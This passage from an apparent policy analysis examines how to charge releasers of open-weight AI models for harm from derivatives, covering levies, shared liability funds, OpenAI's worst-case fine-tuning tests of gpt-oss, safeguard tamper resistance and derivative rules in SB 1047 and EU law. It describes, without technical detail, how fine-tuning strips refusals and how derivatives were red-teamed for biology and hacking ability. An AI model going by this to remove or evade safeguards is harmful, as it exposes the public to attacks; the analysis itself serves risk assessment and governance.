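Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply EPR to AI models, so this section adapts one from the rules for waste. The table matches the main duties to their equivalents for AI models and shows whether a releaser could still perform them once other people have copies.

| Duty for waste | Equivalent for open weights | Possible after release? |
|---|---|---|
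| Take products back | Delete or recall copies | No, though the releaser can ask repositories to remove public ones |
| Sort what comes back | Search repositories for dangerous derivatives and test them | Yes, for public derivatives |
| Supply information | Report incidents and warn likely targets | Yes, if the releaser learns of the incident |
| Pay for treatment | Fund defences and compensate victims | Yes, while the releaser has money |
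| Improve the design | Build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, in return for a lower fee | No, because existing copies would not change |

Monitoring is the most useful new duty. In the hospital example, the attacker couldn't strip the safeguards himself, so he relied on a model that other people had uploaded. If monitors had found the hobbyist's upload and the repository had removed it quickly, the attacker might never have obtained the merged version. Monitoring would not have stopped someone skilled enough to strip the safeguards privately.

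The cost looks manageable if most of the testing is automatic. Suppose, using invented prices, that an automatic test costs $20 and a thorough expert examination costs $20,000. Testing all 170,000 or so derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family automatically would cost $3.4 million, and having experts examine the 100 most worrying ones would add $2 million. Having experts examine every derivative would cost $3.4 billion.

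A common body should look for derivatives and bill the releasers for the work. A releaser has little reason to look hard for derivatives that would embarrass it, and when a model is merged from several others, each releaser may leave the search to the rest. The body could also receive reports from a hospital that knew an AI model was involved in an incident but not which one. Some of the money could pay for stronger security at likely targets, as the revenue from a levy could.

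The Swedish fund for cars offers a way to correct fees that were wrong at the start. Suppose a releaser deposits $4 million to cover five years of monitoring and incident response for its model. If the work costs $1.5 million, the fund returns $2.5 million plus interest. If it costs $7 million and the releaser has dissolved, the other members pay the missing $3 million. A releaser wouldn't have to prove that nobody had misused its model, as it would with an assurance bond. However, the fund can count only recorded costs, so a releaser would get the same refund if all the damage done by its model's derivatives went undetected as it would if the model were harmless.

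The fees would also be too small to discourage a dangerous release. The OECD stresses that an EPR fee is a payment for a service, not a tax, and EU law limits the fees to the cost of efficient waste management. If AI fees were set the same way, a releaser might pay a few million dollars for monitoring but nothing for the small chance of a $100 billion disaster. A government that wanted releasers to take that chance into account would still need a levy or insurance.

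A discount for tested safeguards would have the same problem, because even a large percentage of a small fee is a small sum. The discount would also have to depend on how well the safeguards survived modification. If it depended instead on how often the published model refuses harmful requests, releasers would probably raise that rate and leave derivatives as dangerous as before, much as the players in the experiment made their products lighter.

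### Where the comparison with waste fails

Every fridge eventually becomes waste, and a recycler can weigh it and usually identify its maker, whereas most copies of a model never harm anyone, and nobody knows how many copies exist. Recycling a tonne of old fridges leaves a tonne less waste, but deleting one copy of a dangerous model does nothing to the others, and anyone who has one can copy it for free.

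Costs are easier to divide among the producers of mixed waste than among the releasers of models that are later merged. If two companies' bottles end up in the same bin, a scheme can still charge each company by the weight of the bottles it sold. A merged model may be dangerous only because it combines knowledge from one parent model with programming ability from another, and no measure like weight shows how to divide the cost between the parents' releasers.

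When used goods are exported, the EPR fees paid on them stay in the country that collected them, and the OECD knows of no case in which anyone has dealt with this effectively. A phone sold in Germany may become waste in Ghana, where the German fee does not pay for its treatment. Model weights can reach every country within minutes of release, so a national fund would collect from releasers in its own country while much of the harm might occur elsewhere.

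Litter is a closer comparison than ordinary waste because it provides a precedent for charging producers for what anonymous people do. Some countries now make producers pay to clean up litter from their products. The OECD's *New Aspects of EPR* discusses littering as one of several possible extensions of the policy. However, a city can see litter and estimate the cleanup cost from last year's bill, which may not be possible for harm from a model's derivatives.

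### Making the industry pay for one firm's disaster

The closest AI proposal to a collective scheme concerns liability. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when one leading AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the others should pay the rest. He takes the idea from the funds that American states use to pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

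Companies that might have to pay for a competitor's disaster would have a reason to watch that competitor. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, share safety research or insure one another, and suggests exempting such agreements from competition law if necessary.

The obvious worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the other companies would pay nothing until the responsible company had paid all it could. He recognises that bankrupting a company could backfire if, for example, it was close to a safety breakthrough, so he considers having the others contribute sooner, in which case the responsible company might have to repay them over time. He also points out that companies already take risks that could cause more damage than they can pay for, leaving the public to bear the rest. Moving that cost to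 competitors would at least place it on people who can put pressure on the company.

In the earlier example of a firm worth $1 billion, a $2 million safeguard would reduce the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.0002 to 0.0001, but would be worth only $0.1 million a year to the firm. Under Friedman's scheme, it would also be worth $9.9 million a year to the firm's competitors, who would owe the remaining $99 billion if the disaster happened. If there were ten competitors with equal shares, each would gain $0.99 million a year, so any three could profitably pay for the safeguard together.

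For derivatives, this result depends heavily on whether victims can sue successfully. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold companies liable. If victims could trace the model and win in only one case in twenty, the safeguard would be worth about $0.5 million a year to all the competitors together, so they would not pay $2 million for it.

### Whether closed developers should underwrite open releases

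Friedman's article does not discuss open weights, and his formula would work poorly for them because it relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which do not show whether a company keeps its model on its own servers or releases the weights. If a derivative caused a disaster, a closed developer with large revenues could owe far more than a releaser that earns nothing from its models.

There are reasons to include closed developers anyway. They have money, so victims would be more likely to receive compensation, and they know how to test models and build safeguards. Some also bear part of the responsibility, because open models can gain abilities by being trained on the answers of closed ones.

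The reasons against charging closed developers are stronger. A closed developer doesn't control how a competitor trains its model or whether it publishes the weights, so charging it conflicts with the principle, set out on dri.es, that responsibility should follow control. It can press a competitor to delay a release, but it can't monitor the copies afterwards any better than the releaser can. It would also have a commercial motive to seek delays, since open models compete with its own product. An exemption from competition law could let several closed developers agree to obstruct a free rival and call this a safety measure.

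Foreign releases make the problem worse. If a derivative of a Chinese model caused the disaster and the model's developer refused to pay into the pool, American companies could owe nearly the whole amount, even though they had little influence over the release.

A fairer pool would include only companies that release capable open weights and that the government can make pay. Google, Meta and OpenAI would belong to it because they have released open models, so it would not lack money. But they might object to guaranteeing releases by much poorer members. Any of them could also avoid responsibility for future disasters by keeping its next model closed, unless the law made it answer for the weights it had already published.

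## Estimating the risk of derivatives that do not yet exist

A levy, an insurance premium and a company's share of a common fund all depend on an estimate of the harm that a model's derivatives will do. The payment is due before anyone has made those derivatives. The $25 million levy in the earlier example used invented figures, chiefly a 0.0001 annual chance of a $100 billion loss. To base the levy on evidence instead, an official would have to break that chance into parts and work out which of them can be measured.

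### The parts of the estimate

For one kind of attack, the harm that a release adds in a year is roughly

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × L

where N is the number of people or groups who try, p₁ is each one's chance of success with a derivative of the new model, p₀ is their chance with whatever they would otherwise have used, and L is the loss from a successful attack. Suppose 50 groups try each year, and the derivative raises each group's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million:

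50 × (0.000002 − 0.000001) × $100 billion = $5 million a year

Over five years that comes to $25 million, the same as the levy in the earlier example. The formula assumes that the release doesn't change how many groups attempt attacks. If another 25 groups did so because attacks had become easier, the added harm would double to $10 million a year.

The chance p₁ depends in turn on what a modified model can do, so there are five things to estimate. The table gives a rough judgement of how much anyone can learn about each before release.

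| Part of the estimate | What anyone can learn before release |
|---|---|
| What a modified copy can do | A good deal, by modifying a copy and testing it, though attackers may later do better |
| How many people will try | Very little, beyond hints from past crimes and intelligence reports |
| How far the copy raises their chance of success | Something, from trials with volunteers, but these are slow and small |
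| The loss if one succeeds | A wide range, from past disasters and simulations |
| What they could do without it | A good deal about the day of release, by testing rival models, but less about later years |

Tse and colleagues divide the problem differently, into the setting in which people use a model, who might cause harm, which abilities make the harm possible, and how well society could withstand it. They would have developers weigh all four in a single judgement. That may be enough to decide whether to publish, since the answer is yes, no or not yet. But a general judgement that the risk is tolerable does not help a tax office choose between $2.5 million and $25 million.

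The number of attackers is especially hard to estimate. Tse and colleagues sort possible attackers into ordinary users who run what others have made, skilled developers with modest equipment, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also proposes classifying attackers before a release. Such classifications help testers decide how strong an attacker to imitate, but they don't show how many attackers of each type there will be. The count must also include people who could never have modified the model themselves, because one capable team can give them a modified version.

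### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, is probably the best-documented attempt to measure what a derivative could do. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, OpenAI deliberately modified the model before release to see how dangerous a derivative could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method and results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that earlier releasers had usually reported how often the published model refused harmful requests, which is poor evidence about an altered copy.

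The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one extensively. To imitate this attacker, they first trained a copy to stop refusing harmful requests. It then complied with nearly all of them and kept its general ability. They also trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist material, and another in hacking, using puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match.

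The comparison models were three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its internal safety rules. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and below it on the others. The non-profit SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the modified model did, on average, about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most of the tests at least one existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. The modified gpt-oss was also worse than human experts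 at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

The extra training made little difference to how well the models hacked. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and all the models failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless the testers gave them hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The result is a poor guide to newer models because a model that is better at long tasks could overcome those weaknesses without special training in hacking.

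OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either area. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what open models already offered, without advancing it substantially.

OpenAI did not give the rival models the same extra training, so the comparison may understate their danger and overstate the risk that gpt-oss adds. But a real attacker might have better training data or tools and get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Many of the score differences were also small enough to be chance, and most of the tests substituted harmless questions for dangerous ones.

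METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations fully implemented. In the sixth, it asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were. If a levy depended on thresholds like these, nobody outside the company could check how far below them a model was.

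OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined one, or companies that might make the model dangerous by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights. The start-up might have no harmful purpose, but its derivative could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI compared its model with a "moving target" and decided without external oversight. METR's review partly addresses the second objection, although METR could only advise. The first matters more for setting a price. OpenAI's tests produced scores and a comparison with other models available that summer, but no probability of disaster, and there is no established way to convert a five-point difference on a biology test into one.

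### How few releasers run such tests

gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release, as far as Casper and colleagues knew when they wrote their paper, which a journal published in March 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without comparable evaluations, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel.

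The American company Thinking Machines Lab later ran a comparable test on Inkling, an open-weight model it released on 15 July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, early access for four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. One of these organisations, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, reports that the evaluation included versions with their refusals suppressed.

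Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. Test scores can miss this, since two models with equal scores may not be equally convenient for an attacker. As with gpt-oss, the conclusion about risk came from a developer that wanted to release the model.

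These two releases are exceptions. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, proposes four criteria for evaluations that take account of the particular risks of open weights. Of the 37 families of open-weight models it covers, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none. The review appeared in May, before Inkling. Developers rarely evaluate open models in the way it recommends, but this doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous, since some may be too weak to need such evaluations.

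A tax office would therefore have no suitable test results for most existing models. It could run the tests itself, or charge releasers of capable but untested models a high default rate, which they could reduce by paying for independent tests. The default rate would give developers a reason to test, which a levy based only on bad results would not. But expensive tests would burden small laboratories, so the tax office would need a cheap preliminary check to exempt weak models.

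### Whether safeguards survive

A lower charge for safer models makes sense only if their safeguards keep working in derivatives. Tamper resistance is how well safeguards survive modification by someone who holds the weights. Developers have tried to improve it mainly by training a finished model to resist changes or "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data from the beginning.

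The results for finished models are discouraging. Developers often report that their new defences withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. The report, which draws on experts from 30 countries, calls the technical protections for open-weight models immature.

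Comparisons between defences are also unreliable because there is no standard way to measure tamper resistance. *TamperBench* (2026) finds that researchers use different data, attacks and scores. It offers a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models. A shared benchmark would make a discount easier to administer, but developers could then build defences that work only against the attacks it includes. Casper and colleagues worry that weak testing encourages superficial safeguards.

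The time a safeguard lasts matters as much as its initial strength. Suppose a safeguard cuts the expected harm by 40% while it works, and somebody removes it and shares the result after three months. If the harm would otherwise be spread evenly over five years, the safeguard prevents only 2% of it:

0.4 × 3/60 = 0.02

The correct discount on a $25 million levy is then $500,000. A tax office that tested only the published model would give a discount of $10 million.

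Filtering the training data works better than patching a model after training, because making a model compliant doesn't give it knowledge it never had. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far more strongly than patched models, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. In one study that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

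But OpenAI found little benefit from reducing the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, which included roughly halving several biology datasets. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This result may differ from those of the other studies because halving the material on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and complain that developers often do not publish how much material they removed.

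Filtering also has limits that a better filter would not overcome. A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject may be able to use a textbook or scientific paper that an attacker gives it. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a general tendency, such as a willingness to produce abusive text. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, because the knowledge that helps attackers also helps defenders. A discount for thorough filtering is therefore easier to justify for biological risks than for cyberattacks.

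### From test scores to successful attacks

Even a perfect test of a model's knowledge would not show how much the model helps a person. A novice may misunderstand correct instructions, lack practical skill or fail for reasons unrelated to information. The 2023 exercise by Gopal and colleagues could not measure the model's added help because it had no control group that used only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology work in a real laboratory, either with mid-2025 AI models or with only the internet. About 5.2% of the people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Only about nine people completed the sequence in total, so the difference is well within what chance could produce.

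The results for individual tasks were somewhat more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with effects ranging from slightly hindering a novice to more than doubling their chance of success.

This example applies those figures directly to the levy formula. If 50 groups try each year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 billion loss without the model, a multiplier of 1.4 gives a five-year levy of $10 million. The top of the interval gives about $40 million, and the bottom gives no levy.

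This calculation probably understates the uncertainty, because a real attack has many steps. If AI multiplied the chance of completing each of five independent steps by 1.4, success in all five would be more than five times as likely. With a multiplier of 2.62, it would be over 120 times as likely, and with 0.74, about a fifth as likely. One reason to distrust such multiplication is that the group with AI in the trial did no better on the full sequence.

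The participants were also novices, and a modified model might help a trained biologist more or less than it helps a beginner. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to exist. Newer models are much more capable, so the 1.4 estimate may be too low for them, but nobody can say by how much. Each trial takes months, and developers have usually released better models by the time its results appear.

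### What attackers could do anyway

In the formula, marginal risk depends on the difference between p₁ and p₀. The baseline, p₀, depends mainly on the best open model already available, but also on closed models, which attackers can sometimes trick into helping them. OpenAI allowed for this in its biology tests by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. That comparison assumes attackers can get past all of o3's safeguards, and it ignores the risk that OpenAI will notice them and close their accounts. It therefore tends to understate the added risk of an open release.

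The time by which open models trail closed ones indicates how soon somebody else is likely to publish an equivalent. Estimates of that lag vary:

| Source | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, using estimates from 2024 and 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Bengio and colleagues, November 2025 | Less than a year, and shrinking |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | About 6 months, and steady for several years |
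| Hugging Face, autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months on some benchmarks |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing, so the lower recent figures don't prove that the gap is closing. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a commentator's estimate, and Hugging Face reports on the progress of open models that it hosts. The lag also depends on the task. According to CBS News, Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but outperforms some of their advanced models at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

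In the earlier example of two companies, the first release added about $3.3 million of harm because an equivalent was four months away. A lag of two months would have added about $1.7 million, and a lag of a year would have added $10 million. Disagreement about the lag alone can therefore change the levy by a factor of six.

The lag gives officials some time to prepare. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, called closed models good indicators of what open models may later be able to do. A tax office could study the risks of today's closed models to prepare rates for the open models that are likely to follow. Studying closed models can't reveal every risk, though, because outsiders can't freely modify them.

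A release's added risk can fall over time, because equivalent models appear and defenders fix weaknesses. It can also rise, because people find better ways to modify the model and connect it to new tools. The $25 million levy was based on the release's share of the risk staying constant. If that share halved every year, the levy would fall to about $9.7 million. If better methods also doubled the total risk every year, the added harm would stay at $5 million a year. If they raised the total risk by only 50% a year, the five-year levy would be about $15 million. Nobody knows at the time of release which trend will be stronger.

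Comparing new models with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten successive releases raises the total risk by 5%, each may look harmless compared with the one before it, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. A levy handles it better than a rule that allows any release whose added risk is small, because each releaser pays for its own 5%. But the levy would need tests that can detect a 5% change in risk, and the gpt-oss tests often could not distinguish models whose scores differed by several points.

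### From $250,000 to $250 million

Keep all the other figures in the levy example the same and change only the annual probability of disaster:

| Annual probability of a $100 billion loss | Five-year levy |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | $250,000 |
| 0.00001 | $2.5 million |
| 0.0001 | $25 million |
| 0.001 | $250 million |

A large company would hardly notice the lowest levy, and the highest would stop almost any free release. A decade without a disaster is likely at every probability in the table, so experience will not soon show which probability is right. The evidence from gpt-oss, Inkling and the laboratory trial does not settle the question either, because it concerns what models can do and how much they help novices. The number of serious attackers remains largely a guess.

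If an official considers all four probabilities in the table equally likely, the expected harm depends on their average, about 0.00028, rather than on a figure in the middle, and the levy is about $69 million. The highest probability contributes 90% of that levy. If the official decides that 0.001 is not credible and averages the other three, the levy falls to about $9 million. The levy therefore depends mostly on how much weight the official gives the most pessimistic estimate, which is also the hardest to check.

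Tse and colleagues accept that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open weights than for models on a developer's own servers, and they want developers to report that uncertainty. A published range would show it better than a single figure, but a tax bill has to state one amount. A releaser billed $69 million could reasonably ask a court why it did not owe $9 million instead.

### Whether a rough price is better than none

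Supporters of a levy can reply that charging nothing also requires an estimate, because it treats the expected harm as zero. If that is certainly wrong for the most capable models, a rough charge may be better than none. The acceptable margin of error depends on whether the charge is too high or too low.

Suppose the true expected harm of each release is $25 million, potential releases are spread evenly in value from nothing to several hundred million dollars, and the releaser collects all of that value. With no levy, every release worth less than $25 million goes ahead, although it does more harm than good. A levy of $40 million stops those releases, but it also stops the ones worth between $25 million and $40 million, which would do more good than harm. The excessive levy costs society about a third as much as having no levy, because it leads to the wrong decision on fewer releases and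 loses less on each.

Under these assumptions, a levy is better than nothing as long as it is less than twice the correct amount. At twice that amount, $50 million, it would do as much damage as having no levy, and at $250 million it would do 81 times as much. A levy that is too low can't do worse than no levy, but it may achieve little. A levy of $2.5 million would remove only about a fifth of the loss.

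A rough levy can also encourage precautions. At the correct levy of $25 million, a safeguard that costs $3 million and cuts the expected harm by 40% over the five years would save the releaser $10 million in levy. The releaser would still adopt it at any levy above $7.5 million, so officials could set the levy at a third of the correct amount and get the same decision. They would only need to measure the 40% reduction reasonably well. Testers can compare two versions of the same model more easily than they can estimate the annual chance of a disaster, which is a good reason to have a levy with discounts even if its overall level is rough.

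The argument for a rough price fails if the discounts lead releasers to spend money on safeguards that pass the tests but disappear from the first derivative. It also fails if outsiders gain as much from a release as they are expected to lose, because the correct levy is then zero and any charge makes matters worse.

A rough levy would also do damage if a government used it instead of deciding whether a release should happen. A company might willingly pay $25 million to publish a model whose true expected harm was $250 million. The levy would still be better than nothing, but worse than a rule that required independent tests and allowed officials to refuse permission.

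The twofold limit is hard to meet when credible estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. A low initial levy would reduce the risk of overcharging, and officials could raise it for later releases if tests or recorded misuse justified an increase. But they could not collect more for a model that proved far more dangerous than they had assumed, unless the law had required the releaser to agree to further payments before publishing the weights.

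## Which derivatives the releaser answers for

A charge for the harm done by derivatives needs a rule about which models count. The hobbyist's copy of gpt-oss-120b, which differs from the original only in its missing refusals, clearly counts. If a large company trained that copy for another six months on its own data, people could reasonably disagree about whose model it was. Tax offices and insurers have to settle such questions before they set a levy or write a policy.

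Four texts contain rules that a charge could use, though none was written for that purpose. They are a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, an EU directive on defective products that applies from 9 December 2026, and the ARCH Act, the draft bill from the Future of Life Institute.

### California's line in compute and dollars

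The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required AI developers to take reasonable care against disasters, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered their derivatives, so the legislature had to decide when a fine-tuned copy became somebody else's model.

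According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft of SB-1047 counted a model as hazardous even if its dangerous abilities would appear only after fine-tuning. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), Weil predicted that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development, because developers would fear that regulators might call open-sourcing inappropriate. He thought the danger justified that effect.

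Open-source developers objected that they would answer for what strangers did to their models, and that they could not shut down copies on other people's machines. By June 2024 the bill partly met both objections. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP became the developer of a new covered model, and developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill, states that the models open-source developers downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

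Before the final vote in late August, legislators replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care. They also added a cost test, under which fine-tuning produced a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million. This protected people who modify models. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi explained that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning, and neither trained a covered model nor rented out a very large computer cluster, could ignore the bill. But the cost test did not help releasers, because a higher threshold leaves the original developer responsible for more derivatives.

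The final text also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. Under the literal wording, a copy whose safeguards were removed with $200 of fine-tuning is neither a derivative nor a new model. The June version had no cost test and would have included that copy. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, read the definition differently, as requiring at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would still have had to assess the risks of modification before release, but a levy law with the same mistake could exempt the derivatives that legislators most wanted to charge for.

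Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### A third of the original compute

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the guidelines instead use a third of the Act's own thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

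Because the threshold is a share of the original model's training compute, it is higher for models trained with more compute. At an assumed price of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, someone modifying a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would cross it after spending about $330,000. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to spend about $67 million. California's fixed threshold would come to $30 million at the same price. Williams and colleagues report that even before the guidelines appeared, the EU's AI Office had indicated that it expected the Act to cover very few modifiers.

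The guidelines set out who must document a model and, if it carries systemic risk, who must test it and report serious incidents. They don't cover who compensates victims. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains that an open-source licence removes some of the documentation duties but none of the duties for models with systemic risk.

### A product that somebody else has changed

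The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof of carelessness, and counts software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

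A university that gave away a model under a standard open-source licence would probably be exempt. A company like Amazon probably would not, because supplying a model free of charge can still be commercial. Amazon's licence also restricts how people may use Ergo, so a court might not accept that it is free and open-source software. The exclusion also means that the hobbyist does not become the manufacturer of his derivative if he uploads it for fun, so victims could not claim against him under the directive even if they found him.

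The victim would then turn to the releaser, which has a defence if the defect probably arose after it published the model. The releaser could say that its model was safe until the hobbyist removed the safeguards, but the victim could reply that safeguards anyone can remove for $200 were defective from the start.

The victim may also have an argument based on the licence. Under European Union law, a modification by someone else is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the defence fails if the defect comes from a substantial modification within that control. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow modification, so a literal reading of the law could make a releaser who uses one responsible for strangers' changes. A court might well reject this reading, since a general permission is not approval of a particular change, but no court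 has yet decided the question.

The definition of a substantial modification gives releasers a reason not to test how their models could be modified. Where safety rules set no threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's own risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger. A releaser that runs a worst-case fine-tuning test and records the results has foreseen the change, so it has a weaker argument that the modifier has become the manufacturer than a releaser that never tested. A charge should instead depend on what a competent releaser would have foreseen.

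The directive would not help the hospital in the earlier example, because only natural persons can claim. Patients injured in the attack could claim, and the attacker's role would not reduce what a liable manufacturer owed them.

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. If that date counts for every later download, the old law probably governs Ergo itself. A company that sold a substantially modified version in January would come under the new law.

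Victims also need a national law that puts the directive into effect, and some countries are late. In June 2026 only Hungary had adopted one, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). On 4 December Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), an article on a small business website. Until such countries pass their laws, victims there will generally depend on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

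### A chain with a five-year limit

The ARCH Act holds every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development" liable for the catastrophic harms the Act covers. It sets no threshold at which a modified model stops counting as the releaser's. The chain includes developers that built the base model, materially fine-tuned it or released weights that made the harmful use possible. It excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote for a court to treat as a legal cause of the harm.

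The bill's foreseeability condition for open weights avoids the directive's incentive not to look. The bill's five-year limit runs from the release of the original weights, so if someone makes a derivative at the end of year four, the releaser answers for only one year of harm from it. Victims have six years to sue after they discover the injury or should have discovered it, so a case could begin long after the five years end.

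If a model's share of the risk halves every year, the five-year limit leaves out little, because about 97% of the harm the model will ever add falls within that period. If the share stays constant, the limit leaves out much more. The Product Liability Directive allows claims for ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. In the earlier example, a levy covering ten years of constant risk would be $50 million, compared with $25 million for five years.

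The draft bill's five-year limit may not block every later claim. A separate clause makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their models and mentions no time limit, so a victim in the sixth year could try to rely on that clause. A court would probably reject the claim, because accepting it would make the five-year limit pointless, but a legislature should state explicitly that the limit still applies.

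### The same five cases under each rule

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for $200 million and publishes the weights commercially in January 2027. Derivatives of the model later cause harm serious enough for all four rules to apply. The table shows whether the original releaser still answers for each derivative, using California's 2024 figures. Under the Commission's guidelines, "yes" means only that nobody else has taken over the provider's duties. No court has applied any of these rules to such cases, so the entries are interpretations of the texts.

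| Case | SB 1047 | Commission's guidelines | Product Liability Directive | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist fine-tunes the safeguards away for $200 | Yes, if the courts correct the drafting mistake | Yes | Only if the published model was already defective, or the licence counts as consent | Yes |
| A company spends $40 million on further training | Mostly no; the company becomes the developer | Yes | Possibly, together with the company | Yes, if the harm was foreseeable |
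| Someone merges the model with another releaser's | Yes, if the model contributed materially to the harm | Yes, but the test cannot divide duties between the two releasers | Only if the model was itself defective, or the licence counts as consent | Yes, and so does the other releaser if it is a frontier developer |
| Someone trains a small model to imitate its answers | No | No | Probably not | Yes, unless the link is too remote |
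| A derivative causes harm in the sixth year | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the same conditions as before | Probably not |

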